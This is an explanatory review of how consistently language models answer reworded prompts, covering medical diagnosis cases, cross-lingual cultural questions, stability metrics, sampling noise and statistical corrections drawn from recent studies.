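# Do language models behave consistently when the prompt changes? Tests and findings in medicine and culture

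## What it means for a model to be stable across prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The text it receives is the prompt, and two people with the same question will rarely write the same prompt. Stability means giving the same answer to prompts that differ only in ways that should not affect the answer. Researchers have tested it on school-style questions, on opinion surveys and on medical cases like this one, written three ways:

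1. A 30-year-old woman has had burning pain on urinating for two days. She has no fever. What is the most likely diagnosis?
2. For the past two days, a woman aged 30 has felt a burning pain whenever she urinates. Her temperature is normal. Which diagnosis is most likely?
3. A 30-year-old woman has had burning pain on urinating for two days. She has a fever of 39.5 °C. What is the most likely diagnosis?

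Versions 1 and 2 contain the same facts, so a stable model gives both the same diagnosis, most likely a bladder infection. Version 3 changes one symptom. A high fever suggests that the infection has reached the kidneys, so a different answer may be correct.

The same distinction applies to value questions. "Is it acceptable to move an ageing parent into a care home?" and "Is it all right to place an elderly parent in a care home?" are the same question in different words. "How would most people in India answer that question?" is a request to report what a population thinks, so the answer may rightly differ.

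A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt. Version 2 is a meaning-preserving rewording, a perturbation that keeps every fact and the question. A flip is a change in the answer between two versions.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Stability across prompts is an "in-context" property. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, which is everything it receives before it answers. These tests keep the weights fixed and vary only the text, so if the answer changes between two versions of a prompt, the cause cannot be anything the model learned in between. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) separates remedies that leave the weights alone, such as asking in several phrasings and pooling the answers, from those that retrain the model on many phrasings. The first kind has to be repeated for every task or question,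 and the model is sensitive to phrasing again as soon as the user stops.

The context usually has more in it than the question. System instructions are text that a developer places ahead of the user's message to set how the model should behave. A persona is a role that the prompt tells the model to adopt, for example "a happy high school teacher", which is the illustration in Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*

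Two settings outside the prompt, temperature and the random seed, also affect a model's answer. A model builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from weighted candidates. Temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely candidate, and at temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one. The random seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same seed should produce the same draws. Many tests use a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions with lettered options and an answer key, because a program can grade it.

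One recent experiment uses nearly all of these. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5, a single opinion question. The system instructions assigned a profession and a country. The question was in English, German or Spanish, and the two answer options appeared in random order. The researchers ran each combination 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

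### The levels of a stability test

A tester can leave the prompt alone or change one of several things about it.

| What the tester changes | Example with the case above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Version 1, sent twenty times |
| The wording | Version 2 |
| The answer format | The options in another order, or a free answer in place of a letter |
| Irrelevant text | "She came to the clinic by bus." |
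| The role or the earlier conversation | "You are an emergency doctor", or a chat about films before the question |
| The language | The same case in Spanish |

Repeating the identical prompt provides the baseline for the tests below it in the table. If a model gives two diagnoses for the same text, a change in diagnosis after rewording may not be due to the rewording. This variation is sampling noise, and setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove it. When *CAPE* (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to seven models, the answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo varied at temperature 0, while those from Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not. Fixing the seed did not eliminate the variation either.

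*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the first two levels. It took 30 open-ended prompts, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 responses to every version from each of 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to the original wording and responses to its paraphrases. The small drop is mildly reassuring, but a score for overall similarity can miss what matters in a medical case, because two long answers may share most of their content and still name different diseases.

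To test whether a model is stable when only the wording changes, a tester needs a rule for when two sentences have the same meaning. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models, counted sentences as equivalent if they had the same truth conditions, meaning that they were true in exactly the same circumstances. Replacing words with synonyms and changing the sentence structure can both meet this standard.

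Tests of role and conversation change far more of the context. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) gives the model a role, such as Gandalf, and has it hold a simulated conversation with a second copy of itself, which plays the user. The model then answers a questionnaire about values. Because the questionnaire stays the same, any change in the answers must come from the role, the conversation, or sampling noise.

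### Where the tests came from

The basic approach predates today's chat models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a testing method that borrowed from software engineering the idea of checking how two outputs relate instead of whether one output is correct. It introduced two such tests for language systems. In an invariance test, the answer must stay the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline must not change whether the system rates the tweet as positive or negative. In a directional expectation test, the answer must move a certain way, or at least not move the opposite way, so adding "You are lame." to a tweet must not make the system rate it as more positive. Neither test needs an answer key, so a tester can run them on any text.

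CheckList tested commercial services that classify the tone of a text, as they stood in late 2019. Swapping place names changed the label in 7.0% of test cases for Microsoft's service, 14.8% for Amazon's and 20.8% for Google's. In an early test of irrelevant text, adding random links and user names to a tweet changed between 9.6% and 24.8% of labels.

ParaRel followed a year later and applied the idea to factual knowledge. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote and checked 328 phrasings of 38 kinds of fact, each with a blank to fill. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on ..." with one television network should complete "Homeland originally aired on ..." with the same one. ParaRel introduced a set of paraphrases checked by people and a score for agreement that ignores whether the answer is right. The score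 excludes facts with several right answers. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, for example, so a model can name one and then the other without contradicting itself. The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small predecessors of current systems. The best of them, BERT-large, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of phrasings.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested how accuracy changes when a prompt keeps its wording but its layout varies in separators, capital letters, spacing and option labels. Their program, FormatSpread, searches equivalent layouts for those with the best and worst accuracy and reports the gap. The largest gap was 76 percentage points, for one task on LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap across the 53 tasks and all the models in the main comparison was 7.5 points, though the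 true gaps are probably wider because the researchers sampled only ten layouts per task. All of these models date from 2023 or before, and the prompts included worked examples, which many users never supply. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a range of scores over plausible layouts, because a single score may reflect a lucky or unlucky choice of layout.

### When the answer should change

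A changed answer shows instability only if nothing relevant in the prompt has changed, and small edits can change a great deal. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". The wording is nearly identical, and software that scores similarity may rate the two as close, but a model should answer them differently. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues note that a consistent model should complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" differently.

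Some tests now make both kinds of edit, those that should change the answer and those that should not. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) alters logic problems one step at a time, uses a solver to establish whether the correct answer has changed, and compares models on the two sets. In medicine, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases in which only the decisive evidence differs, so that the right diagnosis switches to a competing disease. It tests whether a model keeps its first diagnosis when it should drop it, which is the opposite of instability. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) calls this "diagnostic fixation". In its pairs of maternal and child health cases, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed the altered case about a quarter of the time after getting the original right, though that count includes any wrong diagnosis, not only the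 old one. An invariance test would never catch fixation, because a model that ignored most of what the patient reported could easily pass.

It is unclear whether some perturbations preserve a prompt's meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates prompt variants, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether each variant still meant the same as the original. Variants that added a persona or an emotional stance scored low, and the tool's documentation describes those scores as reasonable. It seems fair to expect a gentler reply to a frightened patient, but a different diagnosis would need a justification other than the patient's fear.

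The most disputed case is whether a model's answers should stay the same when the language changes. Most multilingual medical benchmarks translate the questions, keep the original answer key and count any difference between languages as an error. The opposing view is that good medical advice depends partly on where the patient lives. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, where American and German-speaking practice rest on the same international research but assess risk differently. The American guideline estimates fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, age and gender.

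The team asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same answer in every language or adapt its answers to the culture of the language. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Among doctors and other medical professionals, 65% in Germany wanted the same answer in every language, whereas 57% in the United States preferred adaptation. Language-technology researchers had no clear majority in any country. Respondents had to choose between the two positions, so the survey cannot show whether those who favoured adaptation wanted to change the medical content or just the way it is explained.

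Some of this disagreement would probably shrink if testers first sorted their questions by whether the right answer depends on the country. A drug works the same way whatever the language of the question, but the recommended age for a screening test may well vary by country. Language is a poor guide to country, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A change of answer is much easier to defend when the prompt names the place, as in the care-home question about people in India.

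### Stability is neither accuracy nor validity

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. ParaRel includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, regardless of the subject, and it is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. Real models also repeat wrong answers on single items. For example, BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three phrasings that Elazar and colleagues print. When the team retrained BERT-base to give the same answer across phrasings, but left out the usual accompanying language training, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% and its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

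Consistency is still related to accuracy. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts that it got right in at least one phrasing and 48.1% consistent on the rest, so agreement across phrasings is some evidence of knowledge. If a question has only one right answer, a model that gives different answers to different phrasings must be wrong on at least one of them.

Validity, or whether a score measures what its name claims, is separate from stability. Suppose a model picks option A for every item in a values survey. If the options stay in a fixed order, it will return the same profile each time, but the profile will reflect a habit of choosing A rather than the model's values. Comparisons between models can also be misleading. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B across prompt layouts. When one model beat the other by at least two points in one layout, the probability that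 it lost by at least two points in another was about 14%. A laboratory that used only the first layout could get the same ranking every time without discovering that the ranking depended on details such as punctuation.

A persona's consistent answers are also weak evidence of what the people it represents think. In the experiment by Bui and colleagues, the 11 models playing medical professionals favored giving the same answer in every language 83.6% of the time, and support stayed high whichever country the persona came from. Real medical professionals favored it 53.7% of the time, and their support differed clearly between Germany and the United States.

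The difficulty also affects claims about a model's own character. *Storytelling Makes GPT-3.5 Deontologist* put yes-or-no questions about values and behaviour to five GPT-3-series models after ordinary exchanges in which the assistant had written a poem, a story, a satire or an opinion piece. All four kinds of writing moved text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022, towards deontology, the view that rules, not consequences, make acts right or wrong. Stories moved the earlier text-davinci-001 the other way. The study was small, with 16 sample exchanges and mostly 20 questions per topic, and its authors warn against relying on any single trend. They were criticising an existing set of evaluations that asked such questions with no earlier conversation. Ethan Perez, who led that work, replied that the evaluations measured how often one basic prompt produces an assistant with a given behaviour.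 A score from a single prompt can support that claim, which is narrower than a claim about the model in general.

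## How a stability test is built and scored

A stability test replaces a single prompt with a set of prompts that should all get the same answer. The tester chooses items, meaning single questions or cases, writes variants of each one, and checks that the variants still mean the same thing. The tester then gives them all to the model, converts the replies to comparable labels, counts the flips (changes in the answer between variants), and works out how many flips sampling noise alone would have produced. An error at any of these steps can look like instability in the model.

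### Choosing items and writing variants

Alkaeed and colleagues, whose chest-pain example appears above, published an unusually careful version of this procedure in May 2026. They took 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA-USMLE, a set of US medical licensing questions, and half from DiagnosisQA. Each item has a question text, five options and an answer key. Some tests, such as *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), have no answer key. Its items pair two legitimate options, so a tester can measure whether the answer changes but not whether it is right.

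GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each question text in ten ways:

- spelling out abbreviations
- introducing abbreviations
- turning clinical terms into everyday ones
- turning everyday terms into clinical ones
- reordering the syntax
- moving from active to passive voice
- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style
- changing the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions prohibited changes to numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. If a rewording was not safe in a particular case, GPT-4o-mini had to leave the text unchanged. A program requested up to three new attempts when a variant was identical or nearly identical to an earlier text. Any text that still came back unchanged would pass every later check but could never flip the answer, which would make the tested model look more consistent than it is.

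Writing 2,000 variants by hand is slow, so most testers use a language model to write them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, suggest this may make the test too easy, because a model tends to standardise the language it paraphrases. Hurried nurses and frightened patients write differently from GPT-4o-mini. Alkaeed and colleagues plan to compare their variants with a small set written by people.

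### Checking that the meaning survived

The easiest check to run is text similarity. Software turns each of two sentences into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two lists. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions match exactly. Embeddings mostly reflect topic, so "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can score as similar. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this problem to the usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

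*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.96 between two sentences about grant funding that differed only in that one said "may" and the other "may very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, so no cut-off could have kept the harmless edit and rejected the negation. Medical embeddings do not necessarily solve this. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used one and still warned that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" might score as similar.

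Alkaeed and colleagues therefore tested for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An inference model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The test has to run in both directions, because checking only whether the original entails the rewording would miss dropped facts. For example, "A woman has burning pain on urinating and no fever" entails "A woman has burning pain on urinating", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention fever.

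The team used three inference models, one of them trained on clinical text. A variant passed if at least two models gave a probability of entailment of at least 0.85 in both directions and a probability of contradiction below a set limit. Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each of the 1,776 surviving variants kept the exact clinical meaning. A licensed clinician reviewed the same variants by the same criteria, without seeing the models' verdicts. The judges rejected 23 variants. The clinician looked at those 23 again and reinstated eight, which left 1,761 for the test.

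The clinician accepted 99% of what the entailment filter had passed, which is good evidence that few altered cases got through. But two doctors might well disagree about whether "dizziness" preserves the meaning of "vertigo", and we can't estimate how often that would happen from a single reviewer. The language-model judges are not a fully independent check either, because the team had used their verdicts to choose the 0.85 threshold.

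The clinician also never saw the 224 variants that the filter removed. The test may understate instability, because some of those variants may have been sound but unusual rewordings, perhaps the ones most likely to change a model's answer.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version for factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the paraphrases, and one inference model had to find entailment in both directions, with a threshold of 0.75. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark.

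Even a few percent of faulty paraphrases can matter when testing strong models, which may change their answers no more often than that. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer on 2.7% of questions. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the figure fell to 1.4%. For LLaMA-3 8B, it fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. They conclude that stricter filtering leaves their findings intact, which is true for the weaker models. For the strongest models, a good part of the apparent instability may have come from faulty paraphrases, though the stricter sets also contained slightly fewer paraphrases per question.

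### Running the model and reading its answers

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some medical, and kept the answer options in a fixed order. They took the most probable letter from A to E after the cue "Answer:" as the model's answer, rather than letting it write a reply. This removes random sampling but also any reasoning before the answer, so the scores reflect a model's immediate choice. The team ran the models in compressed form, and a check at full precision changed some worst-case scores by up to eight percentage points.

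When a model writes a reply, the tester needs a rule that turns the text into a label. Sometimes the rule is a simple mapping. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters A to D with numbers or symbols in some prompts, then converted each one back to its original letter. Without that step, a change from "A" to "1" would count as a flip even when both name the same option.

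An overly strict scoring rule can mark correct answers as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters the same science questions under several prompts. Average accuracy was 79.6% under ordinary prompts but 14.2% when the prompt requested step-by-step reasoning, which is worse than guessing among four options. Accuracy fell because the scoring program accepted a reply only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, and the models had put the letter inside a sentence. When the researchers searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 75.5%. They recommend publishing the exact scoring rule and keeping every reply so that others can rescore them. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work to rigid answer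 matching.

For open-ended factual answers, Faghih and colleagues had four language models label each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They accepted a label only if at least three of the four models agreed, including both OpenAI models. They scored flips on maths questions twice, once by whether the label changed between correct and incorrect, and once by whether the answer itself changed. If the right answer to a sum is 20 and a model moves from 12 to 15, only the second method counts a flip, because both answers are incorrect.

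### Turning answers into scores

The original wording of an item is the base prompt. Alkaeed and colleagues compare every variant with it. Their first measure, meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS), is the flip rate for one item:

MVS = number of variants whose answer differs from the base answer ÷ number of variants

Confidence variation (ΔC) measures how far the model's confidence moves. Let C₀ be the probability of the chosen answer under the base prompt, and C₁ to Cₙ the probabilities of the chosen answers under the n variants:

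ΔC = (|C₀ − C₁| + |C₀ − C₂| + … + |C₀ − Cₙ|) ÷ n

If the base confidence is 0.80 and two variants give 0.70 and 0.95, ΔC is (0.10 + 0.15) ÷ 2, or 0.125. ΔC does not depend on which answer the model chooses, so a model that switches from option A at 51% confidence to option B at 51% has a ΔC of zero even though its answer changed.

Worst-case instability (WCI) concerns correctness. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

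WCI = highest score over the base prompt and all variants − lowest score over the same prompts

An item scores 1 if the model was right on some prompts and wrong on others, and 0 if it was always right or always wrong. A model's WCI is the percentage of items that score 1.

The consistency ratio, which Kamal and colleagues use, needs neither a base prompt nor an answer key:

Consistency ratio = number of prompts that receive the most common answer ÷ number of prompts

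They compute the ratio separately for each kind of perturbation. It cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of prompts, so 0.5 is the worst possible score with two prompts but not with ten. Comparisons between kinds of perturbation are safest when each has the same number of variants.

Faghih and colleagues add three versions of accuracy. Strict accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly on every prompt. Any-variant accuracy is the share it answers correctly on at least one prompt. Average accuracy is the share of prompts the model answers correctly for each item, averaged over all items.

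The table applies these measures to four imaginary items, each with a base prompt and ten variants. The correct answer is always A.

| Base answer | Answers to the ten variants | MVS | Consistency ratio | WCI | Strict accuracy | Average accuracy | Any-variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 A, 2 B, 1 C | 0.3 | 8/11 | 1 | 0 | 8/11 | 1 |
| B | 10 B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 A | 1 | 10/11 | 1 | 0 | 10/11 | 1 |
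| B | 5 B, 5 C | 0.5 | 6/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, three of the ten variants give a different answer from the base prompt, so MVS is 0.3. The base prompt and the other seven variants all give A, so the consistency ratio is 8/11, or about 0.73. WCI is 1 because the model was right on some prompts and wrong on others.

The second item gets a perfect score on every stability measure, although the model answers it wrong all eleven times. Weak models often answer items this way. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on paraphrased questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79).

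The third row shows how much MVS depends on the base prompt. The model gives the same answer ten times out of eleven, but the exception is the original wording, so MVS is at its maximum even though the consistency ratio is high. In the fourth row, the model switches between two wrong answers, which WCI does not detect.

For a single item, WCI equals any-variant accuracy minus strict accuracy, as the table shows, so the same holds for the averages over all items. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the "reliability gap". They interpret any-variant accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve. That is plausible for their open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it would not be for multiple choice. A program that picked one of five options at random for each of eleven prompts would be right at least once on 91% of items.

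### Worst-case scores rise as variants are added

Adding a variant can turn an item's WCI from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Likewise, it can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-variant accuracy. Suppose a model gets the base prompt right and has an independent 5% chance of getting each variant wrong. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 5% with one variant, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The model is equally stable in all four cases, and its expected error rate across the variants stays at 5%. A model's errors on real variants of the same item tend to be correlated, so the chance of at least one wrong answer usually rises more slowly.

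When Lunardi and colleagues added paraphrases one at a time, up to five, the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell at each step. The decline was nearly the same when they reversed the order of the paraphrases. They describe this as growing confusion in the models, but some of the decline doesn't need that explanation, because each new paraphrase can add a different answer but can't remove an earlier one.

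A WCI from ten variants is therefore not comparable with one from five. To a smaller degree, the same problem occurs within the medical test, where the 1,761 variants average about 8.8 per item, so some items lost variants to the filter and had fewer chances to fail. This affects comparisons between items or between the two sources of questions, but it does not bias comparisons between models, which all received the same set.

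### Separating rewording from sampling noise

Sampling noise alone can produce a high flip rate. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, whatever the wording. Two of its answers differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, so a tester who collects one answer per wording will find a flip rate of about 32%, even though the wording has no effect. The tester can detect this by also repeating identical prompts, because answers will differ just as often within one wording as between two.

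The size of this noise varies widely by task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) split the variation in creative answers by source. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation and sampling for 11%. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%, so a tester who collected one answer per prompt would have learned very little about the prompts.

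Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others. The second comes from questions that the model gets right under some prompts and wrong under others. A question answered correctly under eight of eleven prompts contributes 8/11 × 3/11, or about 0.20, to the second part, and a question that is always right or always wrong contributes nothing. Because the team ran each prompt only once, the second part also includes sampling noise, so the researchers treat their figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise and prompt sensitivity separately, with ten random seeds for one prompt and thirty prompt versions at temperature 0.

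Kamal and colleagues, like Faghih and colleagues, set the temperature to 0 throughout and attribute any remaining variation to the prompt. This is mostly reasonable, but some noise can remain at temperature 0, as it did in *CAPE*. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies became identical only after the lab changed the calculation so that its result no longer depended on how the server grouped incoming requests.

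Temperature 0 also hides how close a decision was. A model that favours A over B by 51 to 49 will always answer A, until a rewording shifts the balance by two points and makes it always answer B. Repeated sampling at a normal temperature would show this flip as a small shift. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, and recommends averaging several answers per question or using the probabilities directly where available.

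However, repeats have diminishing value. In a statistical model by Žatuchin that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Once a tester has a fair estimate of the noise, new wordings and new items are probably more useful than more repeats.

### Why variants of one item are not independent observations

Two hundred items with eleven prompts each produce 2,200 answers, but the answers are not independent. If a model lacks information about the disease in a case, it will probably fail on most wordings of that case. Treating each answer as a separate observation makes the results look far more precise than they are, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

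Didenko and colleagues quote a formula from survey sampling for the design effect, the factor by which correlation between answers increases the variance of their average. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With eleven answers per item and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. For estimating average accuracy, the 2,200 answers are then equivalent to about 244 independent ones, and the margin of error is three times what you would get by treating all the answers as independent.

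Clustered standard errors correct for this. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and a cluster is a group of related answers, in this case all the answers to one item. Miller's version starts from the naive standard error and adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of answers, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers i and j to the same item. If answers to an item tend to be right or wrong together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered error was 1.9 times the naive one on MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in several languages, and three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

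Several other methods also account for correlation among answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library, uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. It draws whole clusters of answers instead of single answers. Kamal and colleagues used generalized estimating equations, a form of regression for repeated measurements. Their model predicts whether an answer matches the majority answer for its item and allows for correlation among answers to that item.

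Sometimes answers cluster in two ways at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers to up to 116 survey questions for each of up to 2,700 fictional biographies, so answers were related if they shared a question or a biography. Allowing for both kinds of clustering left the estimated effects unchanged but widened their margins of error. As a result, several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant, though the large effects of ideology still were.

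These corrections need enough clusters to work, and Didenko and colleagues put the usual minimum at about 50. When a study ranks models, each model is a cluster. With only 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can have a real rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) raises a similar objection to standard error formulas on test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

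Permutation tests avoid some of these assumptions. To compare a medical model with its general counterpart, Alkaeed and colleagues reduced each item to one MVS score per model. If the two models were equally stable, it would not matter which score belonged to which model. They therefore swapped the two scores at random within items, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often the average difference was at least as large as the observed one. Because the item is the unit of analysis, adding variants does not inflate the sample size. Comparing models on the same items also cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. By Miller's formula, if two models have equal standard errors and their scores correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

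The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether features of a judge's prompt, such as its length or choice of verb, explain how well different judge models agree. The features seemed to account for 26% to 48% of the variation in agreement. But when the researchers shuffled the feature labels within each experiment, keeping the task, items and models fixed, the random groupings accounted for just as much.

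Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive, because about one in twenty tests will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even when there is no real difference. Alkaeed and colleagues made 14 comparisons of MVS and found one significant difference (p = 0.0235), but did not adjust for the number of tests. Under Holm's correction, a standard adjustment that *evalci* also offers, the smallest of 14 p-values would have to be below about 0.0036.

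## How much rewording changes answers to questions with known solutions

Rewording questions with known answers usually moves a model's average score by a few percentage points, but it changes a considerably larger share of the individual answers. Much of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity comes from confusing these two measurements. Some researchers treat the sensitivity as a flaw in the models, while others think crude scoring programs produce most of it.

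### How much comes from the scoring

The main evidence for a flaw is the large gaps in accuracy between prompts with the same meaning. Sclar and colleagues found a gap of 76 points between two layouts of one task. Sadrieh cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat in which the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart and the worst scored 9.38%. Gaps this large are puzzling because developers train chat models on instructions in a wide range of layouts. *Flaw or Artifact?*, from September 2025, argues that the models mostly gave equivalent answers and that the scoring programs failed to recognise them.

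The researchers tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond), and three required written answers (MATH, NarrativeQA's questions about stories and SimpleQA's short factual questions). Each question appeared in 12 templates, which differed in the text around the question, such as the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply. The question kept its wording, so the experiment tested only sensitivity to instructions and format.

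The team scored the results in two ways. For multiple choice, the older method was log-likelihood scoring, which calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one as the answer, without using a written reply. For NarrativeQA, the older method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". The newer method gave the question, reference answer and model's written reply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the two answers matched.

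On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a point. The judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer training doesn't seem to explain the drop. Switching to a judge made little difference on MATH, where the older scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions.

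The researchers also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. They averaged the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of templates. This correlation is 1 when two templates produce the same ranking and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Four open models, log-likelihood | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
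| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of figures are the fair comparison because they cover the same four models. Adding three commercial models increases the agreement between rankings if those models are clearly stronger than the rest, as they were on ARC-Challenge. With the original four, using the judge made the rankings much more consistent, but on GPQA-Diamond the order still depended a good deal on the template.

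Three students then graded by hand one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which the paper presents as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though people did the grading and the model always generated its most likely text.

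The share of questions marked the same way, right or wrong, under every template ranged from 52% on GPQA-Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a question that the model always gets wrong counts as agreement. The model used there, GPT-4.1-mini, got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

### Scoring the best phrasing of each option

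Log-likelihood scoring also depends on how the benchmark's answer options are worded. A model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the benchmark's phrasing of it. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) report in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that their models preferred "speed of movement" to "the rate of the motion", and "Streak test" to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

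To separate the effect of phrasing from that of knowledge, the team trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same documents in different words. One was trained on English web text, and the other on that text translated into Spanish and back. Under log-likelihood scoring, the first model still scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage.

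The team's alternative, ParaEval, gives each option up to six phrasings: the original and as many as five written by Claude Opus 4.6. The option's score is that of its most probable phrasing:

score of an option = highest value of log P(phrasing | question) among its phrasings

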